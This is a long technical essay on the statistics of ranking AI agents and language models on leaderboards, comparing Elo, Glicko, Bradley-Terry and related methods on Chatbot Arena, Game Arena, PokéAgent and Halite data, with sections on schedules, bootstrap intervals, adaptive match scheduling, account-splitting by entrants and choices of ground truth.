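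Bradley-Terry's low F1 score on Arena is hard to reconcile with its mathematics. Daynauth and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82 for Bradley-Terry and 0.95 for Elo. They attribute the low score to strong models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and say the fit overestimated its strength. But a Bradley-Terry fit makes every model's expected wins equal its actual wins on the matches used for fitting, so it cannot overestimate GPT-4 Turbo's total wins on those matches. And 57 ratings are too few to overfit about 184,000 matches. If the held-out matches were a random sample, the fit should have predicted them about as well as any other ratings used in the same formula.

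The treatment of ties is one possible cause. The likelihood in the paper counts only wins, while Elo counts a tie as half a win. A fit that ignores ties estimates a model's chance of winning a match that has a winner, so multiplying that chance by all matches, including ties, predicts too many wins. A split of the data by date could also have favoured Elo, which gives more weight to recent matches. Either cause would be specific to this test and not a general flaw in Bradley-Terry.

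### The advice and Elo's instability

Daynauth and colleagues advise against using Elo to rank language models at all. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small data sets and for large ones with even match counts, and Glicko for large data sets with uneven counts. They prefer Glicko there because a new model could win most of its few matches and rise too high under Bradley-Terry, whereas Glicko's RD limits that rise. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, Jason Mars, one of the researchers, similarly says that a newcomer that beats a grandmaster isn't necessarily the best.

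Their tables support this advice only in part. Arena is the kind of large, uneven data set for which they recommend Glicko, but Elo predicted slightly better there, and both Elo and Bradley-Terry kept more trios in order than Glicko. Glicko's main advantage was stability. When they tried 100 values of each method's main setting, Elo's F1 scores varied the most, especially on SLAM, and Glicko's varied little. But the setting they changed for Glicko was the starting RD, which could have little effect because a typical starting RD has only as much weight as a few imaginary matches, and every model had at least 501 real ones.

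They also found that Elo remained unstable after shuffling. With K set to 25, they ran Elo through 10,000 random orders of the SLAM matches, then did it again. Two models swapped places, with one leading by about 14 points in the first run and trailing by about 14 in the second. Averages over 10,000 orders cannot differ by that much. At this K, the rating from a single order has a standard deviation of about 47 points, so the average should vary by only about a point between runs. They probably used each model's rating from the end of the last order instead of the average. If so, the experiment shows that Elo is noisy, but it isn't evidence against shuffling and averaging.

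### Frozen bots in Halite

An earlier comparison used the finals of the first season of Halite, a programming competition in which two to six bots fight on one board. The bots certainly didn't change during the finals, because the organisers had closed submissions beforehand. The finals had 95,562 games among 1,592 bots. The organisers reset the ratings at the start. They dropped weaker bots in stages until about 400 remained, so each bot played between 73 and 563 games.

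In *A Quick Rating System Comparison*, Haskin fitted several methods to 86,006 of these games and used them to predict the other 9,556. The batch method was Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to games with more than two players. The online methods were TrueSkill, which the competition itself used, and two simpler update rules by Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin. TrueSkill has a setting, τ, which keeps a rating's uncertainty from shrinking to zero, much as the constant $c$ does in Glicko. Haskin also ran TrueSkill with τ at zero, the natural choice for bots that don't change. Haskin measured error as the share of bot pairs that finished a game in the opposite order from what their ratings predicted.

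| Method | Error on held-out games | Same, games in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce (batch) | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| TrueSkill, τ = 0 | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| Weng-Lin, Bradley-Terry version | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| TrueSkill, default | 44.7% | 47.7% |
| Weng-Lin, Plackett-Luce version | 45.8% | 47.1% |

The batch fit came first, and did so again when Haskin repeated the test with ten different divisions of the data, though its lead over TrueSkill with τ at zero shrank to 0.14 percentage points. The batch fit's main drawback was that it took about three hours, compared with one minute for TrueSkill, until Haskin found a newer algorithm that did the same fit in 13 seconds.

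Every method had an error above 40%, largely because the organisers matched bots of similar strength as the finals went on, and such games are hard to predict. Haskin expected games in which a bot crashed or ran out of time to add noise, but removing them from the fitted games changed the errors by at most 0.2 points, lowering them for some methods and raising them for others.

### Why the comparisons disagree

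On SLAM, Elo's correlations with the other three methods were between 0.89 and 0.95, while those three correlated with one another at 0.97 or more. In the PokéAgent analysis, Glicko was also close to Bradley-Terry and Elo was further away. On Chatbot Arena, however, Elo did better and Glicko did worse.

When every pair plays equally often, most methods produce similar rankings. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested 72 ranking methods on 20 language models. In each of four mathematics competitions, every model answered the same 30 questions 80 times. A model beat another when it solved a question the other failed, and every pair met 2,400 times per competition. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average tau between the other methods and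 a ranking by accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95, and between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as accuracy.

Bradley-Terry's agreement with the accuracy order follows from arithmetic if ties count as half a win. The difference between two models' wins against each other equals the difference between their numbers of correct answers, so total score and accuracy rank the models identically, and a Bradley-Terry fit to a round robin ranks by total score. The few methods that departed most from the accuracy order were mainly voting rules, with taus as low as 0.68.

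SLAM's schedule was nearly as even, which explains why Glicko, Bradley-Terry and the raw win rate almost coincided there. An uneven schedule doesn't guarantee this agreement, but it also doesn't determine which method will differ from the others. The PokéAgent ladder was also uneven, and Glicko still stayed close to Bradley-Terry on it.

Elo's distance from Bradley-Terry depends on the noise in its ratings, which grows with the K-factor. The noise has a standard deviation of 59 to 66 points at Showdown's public K of 40 or 50, compared with 19 points at K = 4. Daynauth and colleagues tested values as low as 3 and found that the best K for their data was below the usual 32.

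We can estimate the effect on rankings. If the true strengths in a field have a standard deviation of $S$ points and a method adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its ratings correlate with the true strengths at about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/S^2}}.$$

With $S$ at 130, Elo reaches 0.91 at K = 40 and 0.99 at K = 4. Glicko with Showdown's settings, which has noise of about 18 points, also reaches 0.99. The ratings in the PokéAgent analysis therefore disagree about as much as we should expect if the organisers used Showdown's K, and a smaller K would have brought Elo up to Glicko's level. The Elo method itself can rank agents well, and Plomecka and colleagues note that it was a reliable baseline in recent experiments that measured methods against a known order.

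The K-factor can explain why Elo came close to Bradley-Terry on Arena. It can't explain why Glicko fell behind.

**Glicko's settings.** The likeliest culprit is the rating period. The formulas in *Ranking Unraveled* add up an agent's results over a set of opponents, but they don't fix how many matches belong to one update. Suppose that all of them did and that every model started at the same rating. Every expected score would then be one half, and for a model with many matches the Glicko update would reduce to

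$$r' - r \approx \frac{4}{q\,g}\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $w$ is the model's raw win rate and $g$ is the same for everyone. Glicko would rank the models by raw win rate and make no correction for the strength of their opponents.

The Arena correlations partly support this. Glicko correlated more strongly with the raw win rate (0.89) than with Elo (0.86) or Bradley-Terry (0.81). A single rating period would have made its correlation with the raw win rate almost exactly 1, so Daynauth and colleagues must have used more than one. A few long periods would put Glicko's ranking between those of the raw win rate and Bradley-Terry. The same settings would do no harm on SLAM, where the raw win rate and Bradley-Terry rankings were already almost the same.

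The printed formula for the new RD also lacks a square root. It would turn a starting RD of 350 into about 84,000 after one even match between two newcomers. Glicko predicted well on both data sets, so the code almost certainly used the correct formula.

Halite offers the clearest test of match order because the bots were frozen and Haskin changed only the order of the games. Shuffling the games raised TrueSkill's error from 44.7% to 47.7%, an increase about three and a half times the gap between TrueSkill and the batch fit. Reversing them raised the error to 48.6%, or to 49.6% with τ at zero, which is barely better than chance.

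Haskin's explanation is that the early games matched bots of very different strengths and the later ones matched near equals. In the true order, an online method first learns roughly where each bot belongs and then refines the estimate. In reverse, it processes the close games while every rating is still wrong, and its updates have become small by the time it reaches the informative games. The setting with τ at zero does worst in reverse because its updates shrink the most.

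Chatbot Arena kept adding models, so its oldest votes came from a smaller and different set of models. Glicko's updates shrink after thousands of votes, so it corrects errors from that period slowly, which could add to its disagreement with Bradley-Terry. In Elo with a fixed K, those errors fade as new votes come in. On the PokéAgent server, Showdown's minimum RD of 25 would have kept Glicko's updates from becoming too small.

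The wide range of match counts is unlikely to explain Bradley-Terry's poor predictions on Arena, although Daynauth and colleagues blame it. The model with the fewest matches had 954, which gives a standard error of about 11 points if its matches were close. The model with the most had 30,416, for a standard error of about 2. Errors of that size move a model by a place or two, so they would not make two rankings differ by ten places. A newcomer could rise too high on a few lucky wins, as Daynauth and colleagues warn, if it had only 20 matches.

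If one strength per agent doesn't describe the results, ratings depend on who played whom, and two methods that weight the same matches differently can produce different rankings. Tang and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found that the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent one strength, fits matches among about 200 chess programs badly.

Cycles are a poor explanation for the methods' disagreement on Arena. Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 cycles among Arena's 29,260 possible trios (1.3%) and 19 among SLAM's 165 (11.5%), yet the methods agreed much better on SLAM. Results can also depart from a single scale without forming cycles, but neither they nor Karten and colleagues tested for that by comparing each pair's record with the fitted ratings.

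**Near-ties in mid-table.** In all of these comparisons, the size of the gaps between neighbours decides how much harm an error does. When Haskin broke down TrueSkill's prediction errors by rank, games involving the strongest and weakest bots were much easier to call:

| Games involving | TrueSkill's error |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | 30.3% |
| Top 100 | 42.5% |
| Middle 1,392 | 45.0% |
| Bottom 100 | 38.4% |
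| Bottom 10 | 24.6% |

When agents' strengths follow a bell curve, the gaps between neighbours are wider at the top of the table than in the middle. If 57 agents have normally distributed strengths with a standard deviation of 130 points, the best is on average about 50 points ahead of the second, while neighbours in the middle are about 6 points apart. An error of 18 points moves a mid-table agent by about three places, and an error of 59 points by about ten, but neither is likely to drop an agent from the top of the table to the middle. This fits the PokéAgent result, where all methods agreed on the top three and Elo differed from Bradley-Terry below them.

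Noise in the Elo ratings also explains the reversals between agents whose error bars didn't overlap. After 10,000 even matches each, two agents 15 points apart have separate 95% intervals in a Bradley-Terry fit, since each interval extends only about 7 points either way. Elo at K = 40 still ranks the weaker agent higher about 43% of the time, because the gap between two such ratings has a standard deviation of 83 points. More matches narrow the Bradley-Terry intervals but don't reduce the noise in Elo, so a record of 1.6 million matches is bound to contain many such pairs.

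Karten and colleagues call the disagreement systematic, whereas random noise would push different agents up and down at different times. If Elo misplaced the same agents in the same direction throughout, noise can't be the only cause. Showdown's daily decay for idle accounts could be another, because some agents may have been online far more than others.

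## Uneven schedules and the number of matches

Agents that stay online all week play each other thousands of times and rarely play other agents. If a single strength value per agent describes the results, this uneven schedule only makes some ratings less precise than others. Otherwise, it can determine which agent ranks first.

### A ranking made by the schedule

Suppose agent A beats agent B, B beats agent C and C beats A, each in 60% of their matches. If every pair plays 100 matches, each agent wins 100 of its 200, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating.

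If A and B play 1,000 matches while the other two pairs still play 100 each, A wins 640 of its 1,100 matches, B wins 460 of 1,100, and C wins 100 of 200. The fit puts A 30 points above C, and C 30 points above B. A ranks first, even though C beats it more often than not, because A plays ten times as many matches against B as against C. Moving the extra 900 matches to another pair changes which agent ranks first.

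| Pair that plays 1,000 matches | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | B |
| B and C | B | A | C |
| C and A | C | B | A |

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, by Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, proves that unless the log-odds add up exactly, some change of schedule will change the ratings. The proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the agents, so a single chain of opponents links any two. The rating gap between two agents is then the sum of the gaps along their chain. In the cycle, A ends up 141 points above C if A and C each play only B, but 70 points below C if A and B each play only C.

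The proof assumes that the chance of each pairing stays constant. On a ladder that pairs agents of similar rating, that chance changes with the ratings, and the pairings in turn affect the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues think this feedback explains an earlier finding that Elo ratings may never settle under such matchmaking. Tang and colleagues found that matchmaking also drifts over time in real game data.

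### Giving every pair the same weight

The direct remedy is to schedule the same number of matches for every pair. If the schedule is already uneven, the organiser can divide each match's weight by the number of matches its pair played, so that a pair with 1,000 matches counts the same as a pair with 100. In the cycle, every pair then contributes a 60–40 result with equal weight, and the three agents get equal ratings again.

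If every pair has met, this weighted fit ranks agents by their average win rate over opponents. Voting theorists call that average the Borda score, and an organiser can compute it without fitting a model. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which studies how to choose matches between language models judged on several criteria, uses it as one of its baselines. The paper adds half a win to each side to avoid estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, so one win in one match gives an estimated win rate of 75%.

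The Borda score counts pairs that never met as 50%, which can distort an agent's rating. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its matches against five strong opponents and has never met five weak ones that it would beat 95% of the time. Its Borda score is 55%, but its true average is 77.5%. Bradley-Terry would estimate the missing win rates from the other results, but those estimates depend on its model's assumptions.

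Weighting every pair equally also makes the estimates less precise. In the cycle with 1,000 matches between A and B, the standard error of A's lead over B is about 11 points in the ordinary fit and 18 in the reweighted one, because the reweighted fit gives the two pairs with 100 matches as much weight as the pair with 1,000. An organiser could compromise by capping each pair's weight. With a cap of 200 matches, the schedule's effect on A's lead over B falls from 60 points to 28.

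Plomecka and colleagues tried giving each pair of models equal weight when ranking Game Arena's 39 language models. Compared with their published ranking, which gives each game equal weight, 22 of the 741 pairs changed order and no model moved more than four places. A four-place move would matter to a model in the middle of the table, but four of the top five models were unchanged. Equal pair weights do not correct for near-copies in the field, because each copy adds its own set of pairs.

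### How many matches are enough

Consider two agents 10 points apart, which means the better one should score 51.4% against the other. If each plays $n$ even matches against opponents with accurate ratings, a Bradley-Terry fit gives each rating a standard error of $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The gap between two such ratings has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{347}{\sqrt n} \approx \frac{491}{\sqrt n}.$$

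A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the interval around a measured gap of 10 points to exclude zero, $n$ must be at least $(1.96 \times 491/10)^2$, or about 9,300 matches for each agent.

Even that is optimistic, because if the true gap is 10 points, the measured gap will be smaller about half the time, and the tournament will then fail to separate the two agents. An 80% chance of separating them takes about 19,000 matches each. The number of matches needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

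| True gap | Expected score | Matches each for the gap to equal its 95% margin | Matches each for an 80% chance of clearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 93 | 190 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 370 | 760 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,300 | 19,000 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 37,000 | 76,000 |

By the same formula, the minimum of 250 battles in the PokéAgent qualifier is enough to separate two agents only if they are at least about 61 points apart. With the 24,500 games that each of Ananda Kumar's fifty agents played, a gap of about 6 points is enough. On Game Arena, models in the middle of the table are at most 9 points from their neighbours, and each has played between 3,739 and 10,774 matches. Plomecka and colleagues could separate 691 of all 741 pairs, but only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs.

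If the only question is which of two agents is better, they should play each other. About 4,600 direct matches measure a 10-point gap with the same margin of error as 18,600 matches in which both play the rest of the field. But if one strength per agent is the wrong model, direct matches measure only how the two fare against each other. In the cycle, they would show that C is better than A, however either does against B.

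These figures apply to a batch fit. Running scores have their own limits, shown in the next table. It gives the standard deviation, in points, of the rating error for a frozen agent whose opponents are accurately rated and close to it in strength. The last column gives the chance that the weaker of two agents 10 points apart has the higher rating after 10,000 matches each.

| Method | 250 matches | 1,000 | 10,000 | Wrong order at 10,000 |
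|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, batch fit | 22 | 11 | 3.5 | 2% |
| Elo, $K = 40$ | 59 | 59 | 59 | 45% |
| Elo, $K = 10$ | 29 | 29 | 29 | 40% |
| Glicko, Showdown's settings | 21 | 18 | 18 | 34% |
| Glicko, no RD growth or floor | 21 | 11 | 3.5 | 2% |

At 250 matches, Glicko is as good as the batch fit. Beyond 1,000, the extra matches improve only the methods whose steps keep shrinking.

### Bootstrapping the ratings

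The formula assumes close matches and one strength per agent. Most organisers prefer to estimate the spread from the match record with a bootstrap. The simplest version resamples by match. From a record of 10,000 matches, a program draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the ratings. After 500 or 1,000 repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of each agent's ratings, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval.

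Bootstrapping ratings by resampling matches treats every match as a separate piece of evidence. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people vote on language models' answers, bootstraps its ratings this way with 1,000 samples, but warns that the method cannot allow for one person casting many votes. Similarly, in agent tournaments, two deterministic programs repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position, so a hundred matches between them may hold no more information than two, one with each side moving first.

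Resampling by pair keeps the schedule fixed. The program replaces the matches between agents A and B with random draws from those same matches, and does likewise for every other pair, so each pair has as many matches in every resample as in the original data. Plomecka and colleagues do this separately for each game and seating order, since moving first can be an advantage.

Some tournaments use mirrored matches, in which two agents play the same deal or starting position twice and swap sides the second time. A lucky deal then helps each agent once. A bootstrap by mirrored seed (the number from which the program generates the deal) draws both matches as one unit. On Game Arena, this made the intervals about 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in a bargaining game, because much of the luck in each pair cancels. The average interval over all ten games stayed at 13.8 points.

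Counting one match as several results makes intervals too narrow. In two of Game Arena's games, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another. Counting each of these matches as four results, one for each pair of opposing players, would have narrowed the average interval from 13.8 points to 12.7 without adding any evidence.

Games with three or more players need the same care. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 combinations of language model and surrounding code play strategy board games, three at a table. Each match yields three pairwise results that depend on one another, so they resample whole matches, 5,000 times per game. GPT-5.6 Sol outranked 75.6% of its opponents with one set of surrounding code and 75.4% with another. The interval for that 0.2-point difference runs from −8.6 to 9.3, so a ranking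 based on 120 matches per contestant can leave the order of close contestants uncertain.

Changing the resampling unit does not help when an agent has won every match. The agent also wins every match in each resample, so the spread of its rating reflects only uncertainty about its opponents and the artificial evidence added to keep the rating finite.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap estimates how much the ratings would vary if the same agents played the same schedule again, but not how they would change under a different schedule. If every count in the cycle were ten times larger, A and B would play 10,000 matches and the other pairs would play 1,000 each. A would still lead C by 30 points, with a standard error of only 8, so the interval would be well above zero. If C and A had played the 10,000 matches instead, the fit would have put C 60 points above A, with an even narrower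 interval.

The error from fitting one strength per agent therefore remains however many matches are played, and a narrower interval only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their data sets, which suggests that some such error is normal but doesn't show how large it is.

The choice of opponents also affects ratings. When Game Arena's field grew from 23 models to 39, fifteen of the original models were unchanged, and Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of those fifteen fixed. GPT-5.5, one of the fifteen, fell from 310.6 points (interval 302 to 319) to 283.6 (277 to 290), and the two intervals do not overlap. The model had not become weaker, but it had new opponents. The ranking was more stable than the ratings, with only two of the 105 pairs among the fifteen swapping places.

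Some published intervals are narrower than the formula for even matches allows. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, has an interval 15 points wide after 3,739 matches, but that many even matches should give an interval at least 22 points wide. This is probably because many of its pairings are one-sided within a single game. If it won all six of its matches against some opponent at draughts, every resample would contain six wins, so those matches would add nothing to the spread of the resampled ratings. They would still affect the rating, which would change if the organisers replaced draughts with another game.

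Refitting the ratings with one opponent or one game left out at a time gives a rough idea of this sensitivity. Plomecka and colleagues left out each of their ten games in turn. The same four models held the top four places every time, and the rank correlation with the full table (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.93 to 0.97.

### Game Arena's scheduler

Lopsided matches provide little information, so it makes sense to play fewer of them. Game Arena's scheduler makes this adjustment automatically and separately for each game, repeating the following steps about every four minutes.

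1. It starts from a target number of matches, $T$, for each pair of models in each seating order. The target is 20 in most games, so a pair plays up to 40 matches. In poker it is 100.

2. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished matches, with a penalty that keeps all ratings finite. Inverting the Hessian of this fit gives a variance $C_{ii}$ for each rating and a covariance $C_{ij}$ for each pair.

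3. It calculates its confidence that it has the pair in the right order. If $d$ is the gap between the two ratings in natural units, then
$$V = C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij}, \qquad q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt V}\right),$$
where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A pair with no evidence has $q = 0.5$, and a gap of two standard errors gives $q \approx 0.977$.

4. It cuts the target with a cubic rule. Confidence of 0.95 or less changes nothing. Above that, with $x = 20(q - 0.95)$, the new target is $(1 - x^3)T$, rounded down.

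5. It requests the matches still missing from the new target. Matches in progress count towards the target, so it does not order them twice. If one half of a mirrored pair is missing, it adds that too.

With $T = 100$, a confidence of 0.98 gives $x = 0.6$ and a target of 78. If the pair already has 60 matches in that seating order, the scheduler requests 18 more. A confidence of 0.99 lowers the target to 48. The cube keeps the target from falling much until the confidence is quite high. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again.

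The scheduler saved 61.7% of matches, ranging from 50.5% in the bargaining game to 72.7% in Four in a Row. Plomecka and colleagues report an error that affects this total. In the two team games, the confidence calculation counted each match as four identical results. This roughly halves the standard error, so a gap of 1.3 standard errors looks like 2.6. The true confidence of 0.90 would keep the full target of 20, but the inflated 0.995 cuts it to 5.

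The other eight games were unaffected and saved 61.9%. If every pair in the two team games had played its full quota, the total saving would have been 53.3%. Plomecka and colleagues estimated from simulations that the correct count would have saved 58.9% in total. The error also reduced accuracy somewhat. In simulations of one team game, 1.68% of the pairs that the scheduler marked as settled were in the wrong order, compared with 0.26% under the correct count.

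The scheduler was tested on real results by replaying a complete chess round robin of 18 models and 6,120 games and letting it choose which games to use. It used 1,462 games, and its ranking agreed with the full tournament on 98.9% of pairs, against 97.9% for an even schedule with the same number of games. An even schedule needed 60% of the full tournament's games to reach the same agreement. No pair that the scheduler stopped early was ranked in the opposite order from the full tournament, which eases the worry that checking every few minutes lets it stop on a lucky streak.

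In the replay, the scheduler was good at finding the order of the agents, but its ratings were no closer to those of the full tournament. Their typical error was 36 points, compared with 34 for the even schedule.

An adaptive schedule is also uneven by design, so the cycle problem can affect it. Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and let a simulated scheduler add it back. The three top-ranked models were then rated 61 to 71 points lower than before. Chance in the simulated results did not cause the drop, because replacing those results with their expected values moved the ratings by at most 2.5 points.

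The cause was the mix of matches. Two models may be far apart at chess and nearly level at bargaining, yet the overall table gives each a single rating. Where a game was very one-sided, the simulated scheduler ran only two matches, while the live one had run about seven, partly because it often requests new matches before earlier ones finish. With fewer matches from one-sided games, each strong model's lead shrank. Changing a leaderboard's scheduling rule can therefore move its ratings by more than the width of their intervals, even with the same models and fitting method.

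*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compares ways of choosing the next match more broadly. At each step, an algorithm picks a task and some agents to test on it, then produces a ranking, whose error is measured against a known true ranking. Elo reduced the error reliably. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on results from agents playing Atari games. When individual tasks ranked the agents very differently from the true order, choosing tasks by proportional representation, an idea from voting, reduced the error faster.

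### Opening another account

An entrant can also exploit noise in the ratings. Suppose a team runs the same frozen agent under ten usernames, plays 250 even matches with each and reports only the best rating. The highest of ten random errors is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The best account's rating will therefore be too high by an average of about 34 points with a Bradley-Terry fit and about 91 points with Elo at $K = 40$. A 91-point error is enough to predict 63 wins in 100 against an identical agent. The best account's 95% interval will lie entirely above the agent's true rating 22% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

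*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same strategy on Chatbot Arena, where some companies could test several unpublished versions of a model and publish only the best score. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected top score by about 50 points. Part of that gain is real because the versions differed in strength and a stronger one often got the top score, whereas the gain from entering one frozen agent under ten accounts is entirely luck.

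Teams could have used the same trick in the practice stage of the PokéAgent Challenge, which allowed unlimited usernames. That stage included a hackathon with prizes for the teams leading the table 36 hours after a reset, and extra usernames would have helped most in a contest that short. Karten and colleagues do not report whether any team did this. The qualifier prevented it by limiting each team to one username.

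If a limit is hard to enforce, an organiser who knows which accounts belong together can merge their matches. Ten accounts with 250 matches each become one agent with 2,500, and the standard error falls from 22 points to 7. This works only if the same agent played all the matches.

The other remedy is to select agents on one set of matches and rate them on another, as Ananda Kumar's evaluation does in its playoff. Luck in the earlier round robins had probably helped the twenty agents reach the playoff, but he chose the champion using only their new games against one another, so that earlier luck could not add to their playoff scores.

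Selecting the highest of several noisy ratings inflates the top of a leaderboard even when every team has one account. If twenty equally strong agents each have an Elo rating with $K = 40$, the leader's rating will be about 110 points above its true strength on average. When an organiser awards places by Elo, as the PokéAgent qualifier did for two of its eight places, the leaders' ratings are likely to fall in later matches.

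## What can serve as ground truth

An agent's strength can be seen only in its match results, so any test of a rating method needs a reference rating to treat as the truth. This reference can come from known strengths in a simulation, a very large round robin, matches left out of the fit or a separate playoff, but each of these favours some rating methods by construction.

### Checking one rating against another

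The PokéAgent comparison used none of these four. Karten and colleagues compared the other ratings with Bradley-Terry on the same matches, which invites an argument in three steps:

1. The Bradley-Terry ratings are the agents' true strengths.
2. Glicko ranks the agents in almost the same order as Bradley-Terry.
3. Therefore Glicko ranks the agents accurately.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the comparison supports only the second premise. If we instead assumed that Glicko's ratings were true, we could use the same correlation to show that Bradley-Terry is accurate, and if we assumed that Elo's were true, we could use the same data to fault both.

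Two methods can also agree because they share the same errors. Suppose twenty copies of one agent each play 250 matches against the others. Luck alone would put about 80 points between the first and the last in a Bradley-Terry fit. Glicko without RD growth or an RD floor would turn the same results into nearly the same ratings. The two rankings would agree almost perfectly, although the agents are equally strong. The methods also share the expected-score formula, so if some agents do well only against certain styles, both sets of ratings will be wrong in similar ways.

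The first premise is reasonable if three conditions hold. The agents must be frozen, so that each has one strength for the whole record. One strength per agent must fit the results well. The schedule must also include enough matches to make the rating errors small compared with the gaps between agents. The PokéAgent field met the first condition and probably the third, but Karten and colleagues report no test of fit. If all three conditions hold, agreement with Bradley-Terry shows that Glicko recovers the batch answer while matches are still coming in. This is a narrower claim than general accuracy, but it is what the organiser of a live leaderboard needs to know.

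### Known strengths in a simulation

In a simulation, the true strengths are known because the tester chooses them and generates the results from them. Plomecka and colleagues tested their adaptive scheduler this way, using fifty simulated models whose strengths had a standard deviation of 220 points. A full round robin of 49,000 games put 98.6% of the pairs in the true order, and the scheduler reached 97.7% with 11,625 games. Even with 1,960 games per model, the full round robin put about 17 of the 1,225 pairs in the wrong order by chance.

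The simulated results came from a Bradley-Terry model, with draws and a first-player advantage added in one version. This favours a Bradley-Terry fit, because the fit assumes exactly the process that produced the data. That does no harm when comparing two schedules, but it would decide a comparison of rating methods in advance. A simulation in which strengths drift would favour online ratings instead. Simulations can show how much error a method makes when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real agents.

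*Active Evaluation of General Agents* starts from a true order of the agents instead of true strengths. Lanctot simulated eight agents and fifty tasks. Each task has its own ranking, which is a noisy copy of the true order. The probability of a ranking that reverses $d$ pairs of agents is proportional to $\phi^d$, so nearly all tasks resemble the true order at $\phi = 0.3$, and they vary much more at $\phi = 0.6$. Every agent has an average score between 0 and 100 on each task, and its individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20. Each step adds two agents' scores on one task to the data.

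The error measure combines two kinds of mistake. For $m$ agents, of which the tester cares about the best $k$, it is

$$\text{error} = \frac{m-k}{m-1}\,M_k + \frac{k-1}{m-1}\,D_k.$$

$M_k$ is the share of the true top $k$ that the algorithm leaves out of its top $k$, and $D_k$ is the share of pairs within the true top $k$ that it puts in the wrong order. With $m = 8$ and $k = 3$, swapping the first and second agents gives an error of 0.095, and swapping the third and fourth gives 0.238, because that leaves out one of the best three. If $k = 1$, only finding the best agent matters, and if $k = 8$, the error is the share of all pairs in the wrong order. Lanctot averaged the error over 10,000 steps, so methods that find the right order early get a lower average error.

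The study compares seventeen algorithms. The simplest ranks agents by their average score. BasicUCB gives more tests to agents that have scored well or had few tests so far, then ranks all agents by how many tests they received. Several others apply voting rules, and Nash averaging here treats evaluation as a game between agents and tasks. Proportional representation chooses a smaller set of tasks to represent the full set. The algorithm Lanctot calls BatchElo fits a Bradley-Terry model to all results so far, counting the higher score on a task as a win.

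The table gives the average error for the top three. Its last column uses results from real game-playing programs.

| Method | Simulation, similar tasks | Simulation, varied tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| BasicUCB | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
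| Ranked Pairs, a voting rule | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 (online version) |

Bradley-Terry was never the best method, but it was always close. It also stayed fairly accurate when Lanctot added near-copies of the agents. With eight copies, its error was 0.017, the fifth lowest of sixteen. Online Elo reached zero error on simulated data within the 10,000 steps, and on Atari its average error was 0.037, slightly higher than the batch fit's. Nash averaging did badly because its imaginary opponent chooses the tasks on which the agents score worst, and the ranking on those tasks can differ greatly from the true one.

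The average score was among the best methods in the simulation but the worst on Atari. The simulation drew scores for every task from the same range, which suits averaging. On a real game, one program's very high score can squeeze the others together at the bottom of the scale. This does not affect Bradley-Terry, which uses only which score is higher. A second simulation, based on a generalisation of Bradley-Terry, gave results consistent with the first.

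The Atari data cover 57 games and eight agents, including a random player, a human expert and several trained programs, and nobody knows the agents' true order. Lanctot used the Kemeny-Young order of the 57 game rankings as the reference. Soft Condorcet Optimization approximates that order, so the reference favours this method. The four methods that beat Bradley-Terry on Atari all came from voting theory.

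Lanctot checked the reference on 1,000 simulated sets of tasks at each noise level. The Kemeny-Young order matched the true order every time at $\phi = 0.3$ and put only 0.5% of pairs in the wrong order at $\phi = 0.6$. But the Kemeny-Young order is the maximum-likelihood estimate under the model that generated those task rankings, just as Bradley-Terry ratings are for data from a Bradley-Terry model. The check therefore shows that the method works if the model is right, but not whether Atari games follow the model.

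### A very large round robin

With enough matches, chance has almost no effect on a table of real results. Each of the twenty agents in Ananda Kumar's playoff played 38,000 games, so its rating has a standard error of less than 2 points.

A balanced round robin favours Bradley-Terry, field win rate and raw win rate because all three rank its agents by total wins. They lose that advantage if the tester defines the true ranking by how many opponents each agent beats. More games would make each ranking more precise but would not help decide which one to use as the reference.

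Most complete tournaments are also much smaller than the Exploding Kittens playoff. In the chess round robin that Plomecka and colleagues used as the reference for their scheduler's replay, the top two models finished 6.7 points apart, with an interval from −62 to +67. The scheduler ranked the second-place model first in 77.5% of replays, compared with 47.0% for an even schedule with the same number of games. The reference is too imprecise to show which model is better, so this result doesn't establish a fault in the scheduler. Separating the two models at that gap would take about 20,600 even matches each, and they had played 680.

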